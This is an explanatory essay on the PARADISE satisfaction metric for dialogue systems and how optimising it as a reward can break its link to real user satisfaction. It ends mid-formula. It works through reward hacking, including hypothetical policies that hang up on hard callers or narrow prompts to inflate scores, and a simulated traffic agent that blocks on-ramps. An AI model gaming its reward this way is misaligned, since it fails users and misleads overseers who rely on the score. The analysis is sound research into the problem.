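# Training dialogue systems on a regression model of user satisfaction: why the score can stop tracking what users feel

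## How does PARADISE turn dialogue logs into a satisfaction score?

A spoken dialogue system is a program that talks with a person, usually by telephone, to carry out a task such as finding a train or checking email. A typical system of the late 1990s recognised the caller's speech, mapped it onto a small set of commands and values, and then chose what to do next. Much of the design work went into that choice. A system that is unsure of a city name can ask the caller to confirm it, or carry on and rely on the caller to object. It can ask for one item at a time (system initiative), or let the caller lead and give several items in one sentence (mixed initiative). A dialogue policy specifies what the system does next in every state the conversation can be in.

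Designers at first wrote these policies by hand. Reinforcement learning is a way of finding them automatically. The system tries different actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its policy towards the actions that lead to more of it. In a telephone call the natural place for the reward is the end, when it is clear how things went, and the algorithm then has to work out what each earlier choice was worth. Walker (2011), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, a study of an email-by-phone system called ELVIS that first appeared in 2000, does this with a standard recursion:

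U(a, Sᵢ) = R(a, Sᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵃᵢⱼ · max U(a′, Sⱼ)

Here U(a, Sᵢ) is the value of taking action a in state Sᵢ. R is any immediate reward, which Walker set to zero. Mᵃᵢⱼ is the probability, estimated from the logs, that action a leads from state i to state j, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in state j. An action's value is therefore the average value of the states it leads to, weighted by probability, assuming the system chooses the highest-valued action in each later state. Once the final state of each call has a value, applying the equation repeatedly gives the values of earlier actions.

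*PARADISE* (PARAdigm for DIalogue System Evaluation) scores dialogues with a performance function, a weighted combination of measures whose weights come from users' own ratings. Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed it at AT&T Labs in 1997 as a method for evaluating dialogue systems. Walker considered simpler approaches and rejected them. Counting time or turns is not enough, because what counts as a long call depends on the task. Making callers confirm every utterance annoys them and does not necessarily get more tasks done. Satisfaction alone, in Walker's view, misses the fact that a system has failed if callers did not get what they rang for. The performance function later became the reward for ELVIS. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target, gives a reason to worry about that second use.

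### Task success

Walker and colleagues start from a comparison that Morena Danieli and Elisabetta Gerbino made in 1995. Two train-timetable systems mishear a caller who wants to leave from Torino. Agent A asks the caller to confirm the wrong city, is told no, and then checks the trip details one by one. Agent B includes its wrong guess in its next question, about departure time, and the caller corrects the city while answering. Danieli and Gerbino found that A completed more transactions but that its dialogues were about twice as long. They had no way to tell whether completion or length mattered more.

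PARADISE first separates the task from the conversation by describing the task as a list of attributes and their possible values. The simplified timetable task has four attributes: departure city and arrival city (each Milano, Roma, Torino or Trento), departure range (morning or evening) and departure time (6am, 8am, 6pm or 8pm). Every test caller gets a scenario with a key, for example Torino, Milano, evening, 8pm. After the call, the evaluator compares the values that the caller and system actually exchanged with the key. PARADISE describes the task this way so that agents A and B can talk in completely different ways and still produce the same four attribute-value pairs.

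The measure of success is the kappa coefficient, borrowed from studies of how far human coders agree:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of values that match the key. P(E) is the proportion expected to match by chance, estimated from how often each value appears in the keys: P(E) = Σ (tᵢ/T)², where tᵢ is the count for value i and T is the total count. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. In the paper's example, each agent handles 100 calls with four values per call, so there are 400 values to check, and P(E) is 0.079. Agent A gets 79.5% of the values right, for a kappa of 0.777, and Agent B gets 59% right, for a kappa of 0.555. With the same P(E), a single call has a kappa of 1 if all four values are right, 0.46 if two are, and 0.19 if only one is.

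Correcting for chance lets evaluators compare systems with different tasks, since guessing right is easier when there are fewer options. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that pooling all four attributes into one table lowers P(E), which inflates kappa when the system seldom confuses values of different attributes, such as a city and a time. They also acknowledge that kappa doesn't measure the quality of a solution, so a slow local train scores the same as an express if both match the key.

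### Costs and a common scale

A cost in PARADISE is any behaviour of the system or the caller that should be minimized. Some costs measure efficiency, such as the number of utterances or the elapsed time. Others measure quality, such as the number of repair utterances, which correct misunderstandings. Agent A's sample dialogue has 23 utterances, of which 10 are repairs. Agent B's has 10 utterances and half a repair, because the caller's correction also supplies new information (the evening) and PARADISE splits an utterance evenly among the attributes it serves. This requires the evaluator to tag every utterance with its attributes. A misunderstanding that the two parties resolve during the call adds to the costs, while one they never resolve lowers kappa.

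Performance is then a weighted sum:

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

The cᵢ are the costs, α and the wᵢ are weights still to be found, and N converts each measure to a z-score by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This puts the measures on a common scale, so a larger weight indicates a larger contribution. Without it the weights would mean little, because kappa has a maximum of 1 while utterance counts run into the dozens. In the worked example, calls average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, so a call of 23 utterances has a z-score of −0.83.

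Adding the terms assumes that ten extra repairs lower satisfaction by the same amount whether the call succeeded or failed. Walker and colleagues thought the factors were independent enough to justify this, but noted that later data might call for interaction terms or a transformation of the data.

### Fitting the weights

The weights come from the callers' ratings. The evaluator surveys each caller, then runs a multiple linear regression to find the weights that minimize the total squared difference between the weighted sum and the ratings. The 1997 demonstration uses sixteen callers, eight for each agent, with ratings from 1 to 6. Walker and colleagues invented the callers and their ratings to illustrate the procedure, so the numbers are not evidence about what people like.

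With kappa, utterances and repairs all in the regression, only kappa and repairs are statistically significant. A second regression on those two gives the performance function:

Performance = 0.40 N(κ) − 0.78 N(repairs)

The two predictors together account for 92% of the variance in callers' ratings. This share is called R squared and ranges from 0 to 1. A call with one standard deviation more repairs (about 12 utterances) has a predicted rating about 1.4 points lower on the six-point scale.

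The utterance count drops out, in part because it correlates 0.91 with the repair count. Long calls in this table are long because of repairs, so once repairs are in the equation, length adds little. Callers may still mind long calls, but the sixteen rows cannot separate the effect of length from that of repairs, and the function would give a call that was long for some other reason no penalty for its length. In their 2006 critical note, *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, Hajdinjak and Mihelič advise removing one of any two predictors that correlate above 0.7, because otherwise small variations in the sample can change the weights a lot. They also point out that the original papers never mention standardising the ratings. The published weights of 0.40 and 0.78 can be reproduced from the sixteen rows only if the ratings, too, are z-scores; with raw ratings the weights are 0.74 and 1.43.

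Five of the invented callers show how the function behaves. The last column gives the result of applying the published weights, converted back to the rating scale.

| Caller | Agent | Kappa | Utterances | Repairs | Rating given | Rating predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | 1 | 23 | 10 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 8 | A | 0.19 | 60 | 30 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 11 | B | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 13 | B | 0.19 | 45 | 18 | 1 | 1.6 |
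| 15 | B | 0.19 | 34 | 18 | 2 | 1.6 |

Callers 13 and 15 have the same kappa and the same repairs, so they must get the same prediction, whatever they felt. Caller 8's prediction falls below the lowest mark on the scale because a linear function has no lower limit. These errors are small, but predicted satisfaction (the function's value for a dialogue) and rated satisfaction (what the caller reports) are different quantities, even on the data used to fit the weights.

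Walker and colleagues then use the weights to decide which agent performs better overall, a question Danieli and Gerbino had left open. Agent A's mean performance is −0.44 and agent B's is 0.44. B scores higher, although it completes fewer tasks, because its callers spend far less effort on repairs. Walker and colleagues call the difference only a trend (t-test, p < 0.07).

Nobody should expect 92% from real callers. The four-predictor equation that Walker later fitted to ELVIS dialogues explained 39%.

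The 1997 paper then uses the function to score two ways of repairing a misheard departure city, treating each as a separate stretch of dialogue. Agent A's method reaches the higher kappa but needs an assumed average of six repair utterances, against 1.38 for agent B's. A's method scores −0.28 and B's scores 0.45, so the paper recommends that a system faced with this choice use B's. This relies on weights from whole calls also holding for parts of calls, which, according to a footnote, still needed an empirical test. Up to this point the paper had used the function to grade finished calls, but here it uses it to select what a system should do next, which is how a reward is used.

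### What the ratings add up

The method is only as good as the quantity it predicts. In 1997 Walker and colleagues allowed a single question or the mean of several. The AT&T experiments that followed used a short questionnaire and added up the answers. For ELVIS the survey asked callers about nine things:

- how easy ELVIS was to understand
- whether ELVIS understood them
- how easily they found the right message
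- whether the pace suited them
- whether they knew, at each stage, what they could say
- how often replies were slow in coming
- whether ELVIS behaved as they expected
- how it compared with touch-tone voice mail
- whether they would use it regularly for email when out of the office

Each survey answer becomes a number from 1 to 5, and rated satisfaction is the sum. Walker gives the range of this sum as 8 to 40, which fits eight questions, not nine; other versions of the survey have eight or ten. Using the mean instead of the sum gives the same fitted weights once the ratings are converted to z-scores, but this doesn't show that the answers should be combined at all.

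One of the predictors in Walker's regression is the mean recognition score, which is the average share of the caller's meaning that the system captured, adjusted for utterances it rejected. If someone says "Read my messages from Kim" and the system catches only the word "read", it has captured one of two concepts and scores 0.5. The satisfaction score that the regression predicts includes the caller's own rating of how well the system understood them, so some of the correlation between the two scores exists because the questionnaire asks about understanding.

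One of the nine survey questions asks about recognition, so the satisfaction total overlaps with the recognition score used to predict it. How much this affects the regression is hard to say. One answer can change the total by at most four points, and a caller's opinion of recognition differs from measured recognition, so the regression is far from circular. Callers also care about being understood, which an evaluator would want to know. But if the question about touch-tone voice mail were replaced with a second one about recognition, the weight on the recognition score would very likely rise, although no caller's experience had changed. Recognition has the largest weight in ELVIS's own equation, and part of that weight reflects the choice of questions.

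The overlap may have been greater elsewhere. Hone and Graham (2000), in *Towards a tool for the Subjective Assessment of Speech System Interfaces (SASSI)*, describe a ten-question version from 1998 that includes "Did you complete the task?" in the summed score. In the same experiment, perceived task completion was reported as a significant predictor of that score. If their description of the scoring is right, the predictor was also one of the ten items in the target.

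Hone and Graham's main objection is that adding up answers makes sense only when there is evidence that all the questions measure the same thing. Otherwise, they argue, the total is meaningless, since "one cannot simply add chalk to cheese". They also complain that researchers picked questions by what seemed right at the time, without checking them against other measures or testing whether the answers were stable. The complaint applied to most questionnaires then in use for speech systems, including AT&T's.

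They wrote 50 statements about speech systems, such as "the system is accurate" and "I felt tense using the system", and collected 226 completed questionnaires, of which 214 remained after cleaning. Each respondent had tried one of eight interfaces, among them voice diallers, in-car controls and telephone banking. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, produced six factors: response accuracy, likeability, cognitive demand, annoyance, habitability (whether the user knows what to say and what the system is doing) and speed. These accounted for 64.7% of the variance. If people judge speech systems this way, two callers can give the same total score for different reasons, one finding the system accurate but irritating and the other finding it inaccurate but not irritating.

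The result is only suggestive. Hone and Graham analysed their own questionnaire, not AT&T's, and they acknowledge that the range of systems was limited. Their statistical method, a Varimax rotation, also forces the factors to be uncorrelated, so it could not have revealed a general sense of satisfaction behind all six. Some of the older work they review even supports adding the ratings together. In a 1990 study by Casali, Williges and Dryden, each of twelve adjective scales correlated highly with a single overall rating of acceptability. But they also cite a large 1999 experiment with a different questionnaire, in which the average score did not differ between versions of an interface with perfect, intermediate and low recognition accuracy. A total that does not reflect such a large change would be a poor target for a regression, and especially for a learning system.

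Hajdinjak and Mihelič advised keeping the questionnaire but adding up only the answers that bear on the part of the system under study. They tested this on a weather-information service in two Wizard-of-Oz experiments, in which a hidden person does part of the system's work. Here the person handled speech understanding, so that recognition errors would not obscure everything else. To judge the component that decides what to say, they summed four of the eight answers: understanding, task ease, speed of reply and expected behaviour. In the first experiment, with 76 users, the regression explained 58% of the variance in the full sum and 59% in the shorter one. In the second, with 68 users, it explained 26% of the variance in the full sum and 46% in the shorter one.

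That looks like a good case for the shorter sum, with two reservations. The researchers chose the four questions partly by judgement and partly because the regression could model them well, which makes a better fit less surprising. They also removed about a tenth of the observations as outliers. Before that, the regression fit the shorter sum worse than the full one in the first experiment (39% against 44%) and better in the second (34% against 18%). In their reply, they also concede most of the objection, because they abandon the idea that one total can stand for satisfaction in general. They left out the question of whether people would use the system regularly, which is arguably the one an operator would most want answered. In the first experiment, the regression explained less than 10% of the variance in the answers to it.

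Larsen (2003), in *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability*, found that subjective measures were mostly ad hoc and rarely validated, even in widely used schemes such as PARADISE. Hone (2014), in *Usability measurement for speech systems*, still described progress towards a validated questionnaire as limited and asked for collaborators to help complete one.

### Doing without the ratings

According to the 1997 description of PARADISE, deriving the satisfaction function requires every step of the method, including the user surveys. Once the weights are known, though, evaluators can predict satisfaction from the measures alone, without collecting more ratings. In 2000, Walker saw this as a particular advantage for learning systems, because it raised the possibility of computing the reward from fully automatic measures, perhaps even during a call.

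Walker and colleagues also urge caution in applying a fitted function to other systems or tasks, and recommend refitting it over many tasks and strategies to find out which factors generalise. *Evaluating Interactive Dialogue Systems*, a companion paper from the same year by Walker, Litman and colleagues, adds that a general function would take many more experiments. Neither paper considers whether a system that has learned a new policy by maximising the function should still be treated as the same agent whose callers' data produced the weights.

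## Why can the score mislead once a policy maximises it?

A system trained to maximise the performance function stops behaving like the system whose callers supplied the ratings, but the function's weights still describe calls to the old system. Economists met this problem earlier, in monetary policy. In a paper published with the proceedings of a July 1975 conference in Sydney, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the volume, lists this paper as the first to refer to what became Goodhart's law. The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came about twenty years later.

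Governments at the time hoped to steer the economy through the quantity of money, because the two had moved together in the past. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a survey from the same bank, reports a 1985 comparison of developed countries by Andersen. In each country, the kind of money that the authorities targeted was related to the economy differently from the kinds they left alone, which suggests that people had responded to the targeting. In a dialogue system, the system's own change of behaviour can be enough to alter how its measurements relate to what callers feel, even if callers do not respond to the targeting of the score.

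In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. Here the goal is rated satisfaction, the proxy is predicted satisfaction, and the optimiser is whoever trains the policy. They distinguish four varieties. The dialogue cases in the table are hypothetical.

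| Variety | What goes wrong | Hypothetical dialogue case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing by an imperfect measure also chooses the noise in it | The calls with the highest recognition scores include some in which the recogniser was lucky |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds | The system learns to hang up after one question, and no logged call was that short |
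| Causal | The designer's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal | Yes/no prompts raise recognition scores and leave callers no happier |
| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims exploits the measure | A contractor paid by predicted satisfaction passes callers with strong accents to human staff, so their calls never enter the average |

The adversarial variety needs a second party with its own aims, which hardly describes a program choosing among a handful of prompts. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a related case that is closer. They name it after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. In their model, a regulator rewards an agent according to a metric, and the agent finds a cause of the metric that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the metric. A policy trained on predicted satisfaction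 can do this without any intention to cheat. If the logged system never hung up on a caller, hanging up is a constant in the data, and the policy will learn by trial and error how it affects the reward.

### Noise

Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional variety of Goodhart's law the most fundamental, because it affects every inexact measure. In their model, M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G is the goal. A case with a very high M probably has both a high G and positive noise, so G will usually be lower than M.

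How much this matters depends on the shape of the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model and finds only a very weak effect when the noise follows a normal distribution. When the noise has a much thicker tail than the goal, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top values of the measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a benign regime, where optimisation remains useful, a weak one, where it achieves nothing, and a strong one, where it makes things worse.

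Unlike the M in this model, a regression equation already corrects for noise through the way it is fitted. Suppose the recognition score is the caller's clarity of speech plus an independent error, and that the two have equal variance. Callers who score one unit above average are then, on average, only half a unit clearer than average, and the other half is luck. Reading the score as clarity would overestimate them. A regression of ratings on the score avoids this error because its slope comes from the ratings that such callers actually gave. If the linear model is right, least squares is calibrated on the data it was fitted to, so logged calls with a predicted satisfaction of 30 have an average rating of 30. The tenth of logged calls with the highest predictions are also, on average, as good as predicted. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the regressional variety as probably the easiest to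 beat and advises "just use Bayes", which is roughly what a correctly specified regression does.

Some noise remains in the weights, which are imprecise when estimated from few callers. A search through many policies will then tend to favour those whose scores the errors inflate. More callers reduce this problem. A typical PARADISE function also leaves little room for heavy tails, because kappa and the recognition score cannot exceed 1 and the number of repairs cannot fall below 0, so the maximum score is never far away. A positive weight on something with no upper limit, such as the number of times the system thanks the caller, would be more dangerous.

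Calibration holds for the calls in the log, however, and a learning system produces new ones.

### A common cause

A confounder is a hidden cause that affects both a predictor and the outcome, so the two correlate even where neither causes the other. How clearly callers speak is a likely confounder in telephone dialogues. Clear speakers get better recognition scores, and they may also rate calls higher for reasons unrelated to recognition, such as calling from quiet rooms or being used to talking to machines.

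A small invented example shows how much damage this can do. Let Q be a caller's clarity and e an independent recognition error, each with variance 1, and measure everything from its average. The recognition score R and satisfaction S are:

R = Q + e

S = 0.2R + Q

One extra unit of recognition makes a caller 0.2 units happier. One extra unit of clarity makes a caller a full unit happier, apart from its effect on recognition. The evaluator has a log of R and S but cannot see Q. Regressing S on R gives a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of R:

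slope = (0.2 × 2 + 1) / 2 = 0.7

The variance of R is 2 and that of S is 1.48, so the regression explains 1.4² / (2 × 1.48) = 66% of the variance in satisfaction. This is a better fit than Walker's equation for ELVIS, which explained 39%.

Only 0.2 of the slope of 0.7 comes from being understood. The other 0.5 arises because callers whose recognition is one unit higher are on average half a unit clearer, and clear callers are happier. The slope of 0.7 correctly predicts how satisfaction differs between logged calls, but it is more than three times the gain per unit that would result if the system raised recognition.

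Suppose a policy raises every caller's recognition score by 1 by switching to narrow prompts. The callers' clarity hasn't changed, so satisfaction rises by 0.2, while the function predicts a rise of 0.7. If the narrow prompts also annoy callers enough to lower satisfaction by 0.4, satisfaction falls by 0.2 overall. The function still predicts a gain of 0.7, because annoyance is not among its predictors.

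| What changes | Recognition | Predicted satisfaction | Actual satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator picks logged calls with higher recognition | +1 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| The system uses narrow prompts | +1 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| The system uses narrow prompts that annoy callers | +1 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Callers speak more clearly | +1 | +0.7 | +1.2 |

The function cannot distinguish these four situations, so a learning algorithm that receives predicted satisfaction as its reward will favour whichever is easiest to bring about. A dialogue system has complete control over its own prompts but little influence over how clearly people speak.

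The first row describes selection, and the others describe intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the name causal Goodhart for interventions. When a designer only chooses among existing cases, a hidden common cause can still make the measure less useful, but through noise or a change of regime. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the same structure in language models, where longer answers may tend to be better only because informative answers tend to be long.

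How large the confounding is in real dialogue data is hard to know, because a log of scores and ratings does not reveal it. *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, an early PARADISE experiment, produced this function:

Performance = 0.63 N(mean recognition score) − 0.32 N(user turns)

The 0.63 weight on recognition may reflect how much callers care about it, or perhaps half of it reflects accents, line noise and experience with computers. The difference doesn't matter for predicting ratings of similar calls, but when the function is used as a reward, it determines whether the policy should pursue recognition at the expense of other things. In this experiment the system-initiative strategy scored 0.214 on the fitted function and the mixed-initiative strategy scored −0.213. System initiative limits what a caller is likely to say, which should help the recogniser, so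 its lead may come partly from the kind of gain that the example puts in doubt.

### Random strategies, confounded predictors

Choosing the system's strategy at random for each call, as is often done when collecting logs for a learning system, makes the comparison between strategies fair. It does not remove the confounding from the regression, which relates ratings to recognition scores, because those scores are not randomised. Within each strategy, clear speakers still get higher scores.

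In the invented example, suppose a coin flip assigns each call either open prompts or the narrow, annoying ones, which add 1 to recognition and subtract 0.4 from satisfaction. A single regression fitted to all the calls has a slope of 0.60 and explains 54% of the variance. The slope is down from 0.70 because some of the variation in recognition now comes from the prompts. It still implies that narrow prompts raise satisfaction by 0.6, when their net effect is −0.2.

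In the same log, callers who got narrow prompts gave ratings 0.2 lower on average than the others. Because a coin flip decided which prompts each caller got, this difference is an unbiased estimate of the effect. An evaluator comparing only two strategies therefore doesn't need a fitted function. A fitted function becomes attractive when a system makes so many choices in each call that no log contains enough ratings for every combination, which is also when its predictions are hardest to check against average ratings.

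### When the measurement itself shifts

Narrow prompts can also change what a recognition score means. The earlier request for messages from Kim scored 0.5 because the system recognised only half of it. Suppose the system instead asks whether the caller wants messages from a particular person, then whether that person is Kim, and hears "yes" both times. Each reply scores 1, twice the earlier score, because the caller had less to say. Some callers will find this conversation more tedious than the first.

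In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms this is metric manipulation, or setting the measure directly without changing whatever used to connect it to the goal. Their example is a teacher who changes the grades. Nobody falsifies anything in the dialogue case, and the caller may benefit because fewer requests go wrong. But a score of 1 in the old log meant that the system had coped with whatever the caller chose to say, and after the change it may mean only that the system can tell "yes" from "no".

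The other predictors give some protection. In the voice email function, each additional user turn lowers the score, so a string of yes/no questions carries a penalty. Whether the penalty outweighs the gain from asking them depends on the two weights, which were estimated from calls where the trade-off may have been quite different.

A policy can exploit call length in the same way. Short calls tend to be good when the system finishes the task before hanging up. But if the function rewards short calls, a policy can raise its score either by saving callers time or by giving up on them, and the number of turns doesn't distinguish the two.

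### Calls unlike the logged ones

A term for task success should prevent this, and PARADISE was designed to include one, kappa. But kappa was not a significant predictor in the voice email experiment, because callers completed the task in 33 of 36 cases, leaving too few failures for the regression to estimate how much failure lowers satisfaction. The resulting function has no penalty for failure. A policy that asked a single yes/no question, understood the reply and ended the call would score close to the function's maximum, with perfect recognition and only one user turn, even though the caller would have heard no email.

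The function still summarises the 36 logged cases accurately. Success was nearly constant in them, so leaving it out reduced accuracy only slightly. The function becomes misleading when it is used outside the range of the log. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

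Keeping kappa in the function gives only limited protection. The 1997 train-timetable function of Walker and colleagues includes it, at about half the weight of repairs. Suppose a system hangs up before exchanging any values. None of the four values matches the key, so kappa is −0.09, and there are no repairs. With the published weights converted back to the six-point scale, the predicted rating is about 3.1 for this call, but only about 2 for a call that gets all four values right after 30 repairs. Hanging up therefore scores higher than completing the task whenever completion would take more than about 20 repair utterances. A policy that maximised the function would learn to recognise difficult callers early and hang up on them.

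The system cut off none of the sixteen invented callers, so no rating in the data supports or contradicts the score of 3.1. That score depends on the assumption that the terms add up, which puts no limit on how far saved effort can make up for a failed task. The assumption did no visible harm within the range of the data.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failures into two kinds, and a call that the system abandons could be either. In model insufficiency, one true relationship holds throughout, but the evaluator uses a simplified version of it, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. In a change of regime, the relationship itself changes beyond some boundary. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for. An abandoned call may involve a change of regime if callers who finish a task weigh effort against success roughly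 as the function does, while callers who are cut off are simply furious.

A numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how little of this may be visible in advance. The example is about a model's possible outputs, but the same numbers can describe three ways of handling a call. Ways 1 and 2 each make up 49% of the log, and way 3 makes up 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward combines quality (weight 0.6) with an irrelevant feature (weight 0.4), on which the three ways score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0.

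| Way of handling a call | Share of log | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

A policy that maximises the reward always handles calls in way 3, and average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.40. Yet the reward looks like an excellent proxy across the log, where it correlates with quality at about 0.88. Way 3 is so rare in the log that it barely affects the correlation, so an overall measure of fit doesn't reveal the problem.

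Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observed the same pattern in simulations. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations a base policy produces, and say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. One of their five test environments is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars move among human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the goal is a low total commuting time. The two agree well under ordinary driving. But the policy that maximised average speed parked automated cars across the on-ramps, so the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them stood still. The true reward fell from −2.28 to −57.38 (in thousands). The base policy's data contained almost nothing about this situation because human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely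 on an on-ramp. In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but unrestricted optimisation left the true reward below the base policy's level.

The result supports the mechanism but does not show how often it operates. Three of the environments came from earlier work on reward hacking, so the sample over-represents cases where reward hacking occurs.

### Surrogate endpoints

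Medical statisticians have worked on a similar problem since at least the 1980s. Trials that wait for patients to die or recover take years, so researchers would like to use a quicker measure, such as blood pressure or tumour size, in place of the outcome that matters. Such a measure is called a surrogate endpoint. In dialogue systems, predicted satisfaction is a surrogate for rated satisfaction, and a change of policy corresponds to a treatment.

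A surrogate can track the outcome closely among patients and still mislead about a drug's effect. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts the best-known case. Patients with ventricular arrhythmias, a disturbance of the heartbeat, were more likely to die of heart disease. A drug was approved because it reduced the arrhythmias, but follow-up trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcomes worse. The narrow, annoying prompts in the invented example follow the same pattern, with recognition as the surrogate.

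Ross Prentice proposed a definition in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, reports it, a surrogate should "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint". Prentice turned this into conditions that researchers can check. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* gives them in plain form:

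- the treatment affects the outcome
- the treatment affects the surrogate
- the outcome depends on the surrogate
- among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome no longer depends on the treatment

Evaluators who fit a PARADISE function check the third condition through the variance explained, which measures how far ratings depend on the predictors. For a reward, the fourth condition is the one that matters. It requires callers with the same recognition score, number of turns and task success to give the same average rating whichever policy handled their call. If this holds and the fitted function gives that average correctly, any policy's mean predicted satisfaction equals its mean rated satisfaction, however the policy changed the predictors. Maximising the score then maximises rated satisfaction.

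The invented example fails this test even if the narrow prompts annoy nobody. Narrow prompts add 1 to every recognition score, so a caller who reaches a given score under them is on average half a unit less clear than one who reaches it under open prompts. At equal recognition, callers with narrow prompts therefore rate the system 0.5 lower. Annoyance widens the gap to 0.9. An evaluator who has randomised the strategy can see this gap by adding the strategy to the regression as a predictor. If its coefficient is far from zero, the other predictors don't capture the strategy's full effect on callers.

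A coefficient near zero would be reassuring about the strategies in the log but would leave others untested. If callers enjoyed a particular set of narrow prompts, perhaps because a popular actor recorded them, and the enjoyment raised satisfaction by 0.5, this would exactly cancel the effect of clarity. The coefficient would be zero and the function would predict the effect of these prompts perfectly, but the prediction would be wrong again if the same prompts were recorded in a dull voice. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that meeting Prentice's criteria does not guarantee a causal relationship between the effects on surrogate and outcome. One reason is that the criteria ignore causes shared by the surrogate and the outcome, and comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value is different from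 setting that value by experiment. The review of carotid thickness adds that a marker may meet the criteria for one treatment and fail them for another, and a dialogue system creates new strategies, the equivalent of treatments, as it learns.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* discusses the work of the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who gives three sources for the paradox. The treatment may harm the outcome directly, without acting through the surrogate, as the annoying prompts do. The surrogate and the outcome may share a cause, as clarity affects both recognition and satisfaction. The third and less obvious source is a lack of transitivity, where the treatment improves the surrogate in some people but the surrogate affects the outcome in others. Suppose narrow prompts raise recognition by 1 for six callers in ten, who don't much care about errors, and lower it by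 0.5 for the other four, who do care and keep saying more than the prompt allows. Average recognition rises by 0.4 and average satisfaction falls, although better recognition never makes anyone less happy and the prompts have no other effect.

Medical researchers have doubts about how practical Prentice's criteria are. The retinal review describes the main requirement as a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. The SPIRIT checklist also describes a later approach that requires "causal necessity", meaning that a treatment may affect the outcome only if it has affected the surrogate. PARADISE functions almost certainly fail this requirement, because the usual predictors don't capture much of what callers notice.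 For example, a curt prompt and a friendly one can lead to the same turns, the same recognition and the same completed task, but callers probably wouldn't like them equally.

No realistic satisfaction function will pass these tests exactly, so it is useful to ask how badly one can fail them before a policy trained on it does harm.

### Few policies, close to the log

The argument so far assumes a learning system with a great deal of freedom, but the dialogue systems of the late 1990s had very little. Their designers wrote the prompts and a few alternative strategies, and the system learned only which alternative to use where. Such a system cannot hang up on callers unless its designers have given it that option. If every option already appears many times in the log, and the options differ only modestly, the score may rank them correctly even though its weights are inaccurate. In the invented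 example, the score correctly ranks narrow prompts higher as long as the annoyance they cause lowers satisfaction by less than 0.2.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if one policy in the set is better than another by the first function and worse by the second. If a proxy is unhackable with respect to the true reward, switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. If the reward counts only two of the rooms, a policy that scores higher is never worse. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is better. Roughly, a reward can safely leave things out as long as they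 are worth less in total than any one thing it counts.

Whether such a proxy exists depends on the size of the set. If the set contains every possible policy, including those that choose actions at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions is constant. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. When two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in policy will raise one and lower the other, because the set contains a continuous range of policies. For a finite set, there is nearly always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the statement of this finite-set theorem by adding the condition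 that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

The theorem is encouraging for small sets of policies, but it shows only that a suitable proxy exists and gives no reason to think that a regression on satisfaction ratings will find it. Skalse and colleagues also use a strict definition, under which a single wrongly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never compare those two. They say future work should ask when hackable proxies are approximately safe, or safe under limited optimisation.

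Laidlaw and colleagues supply a result of that kind. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the logged policy, then for any new policy that does nothing the logged policy never did:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

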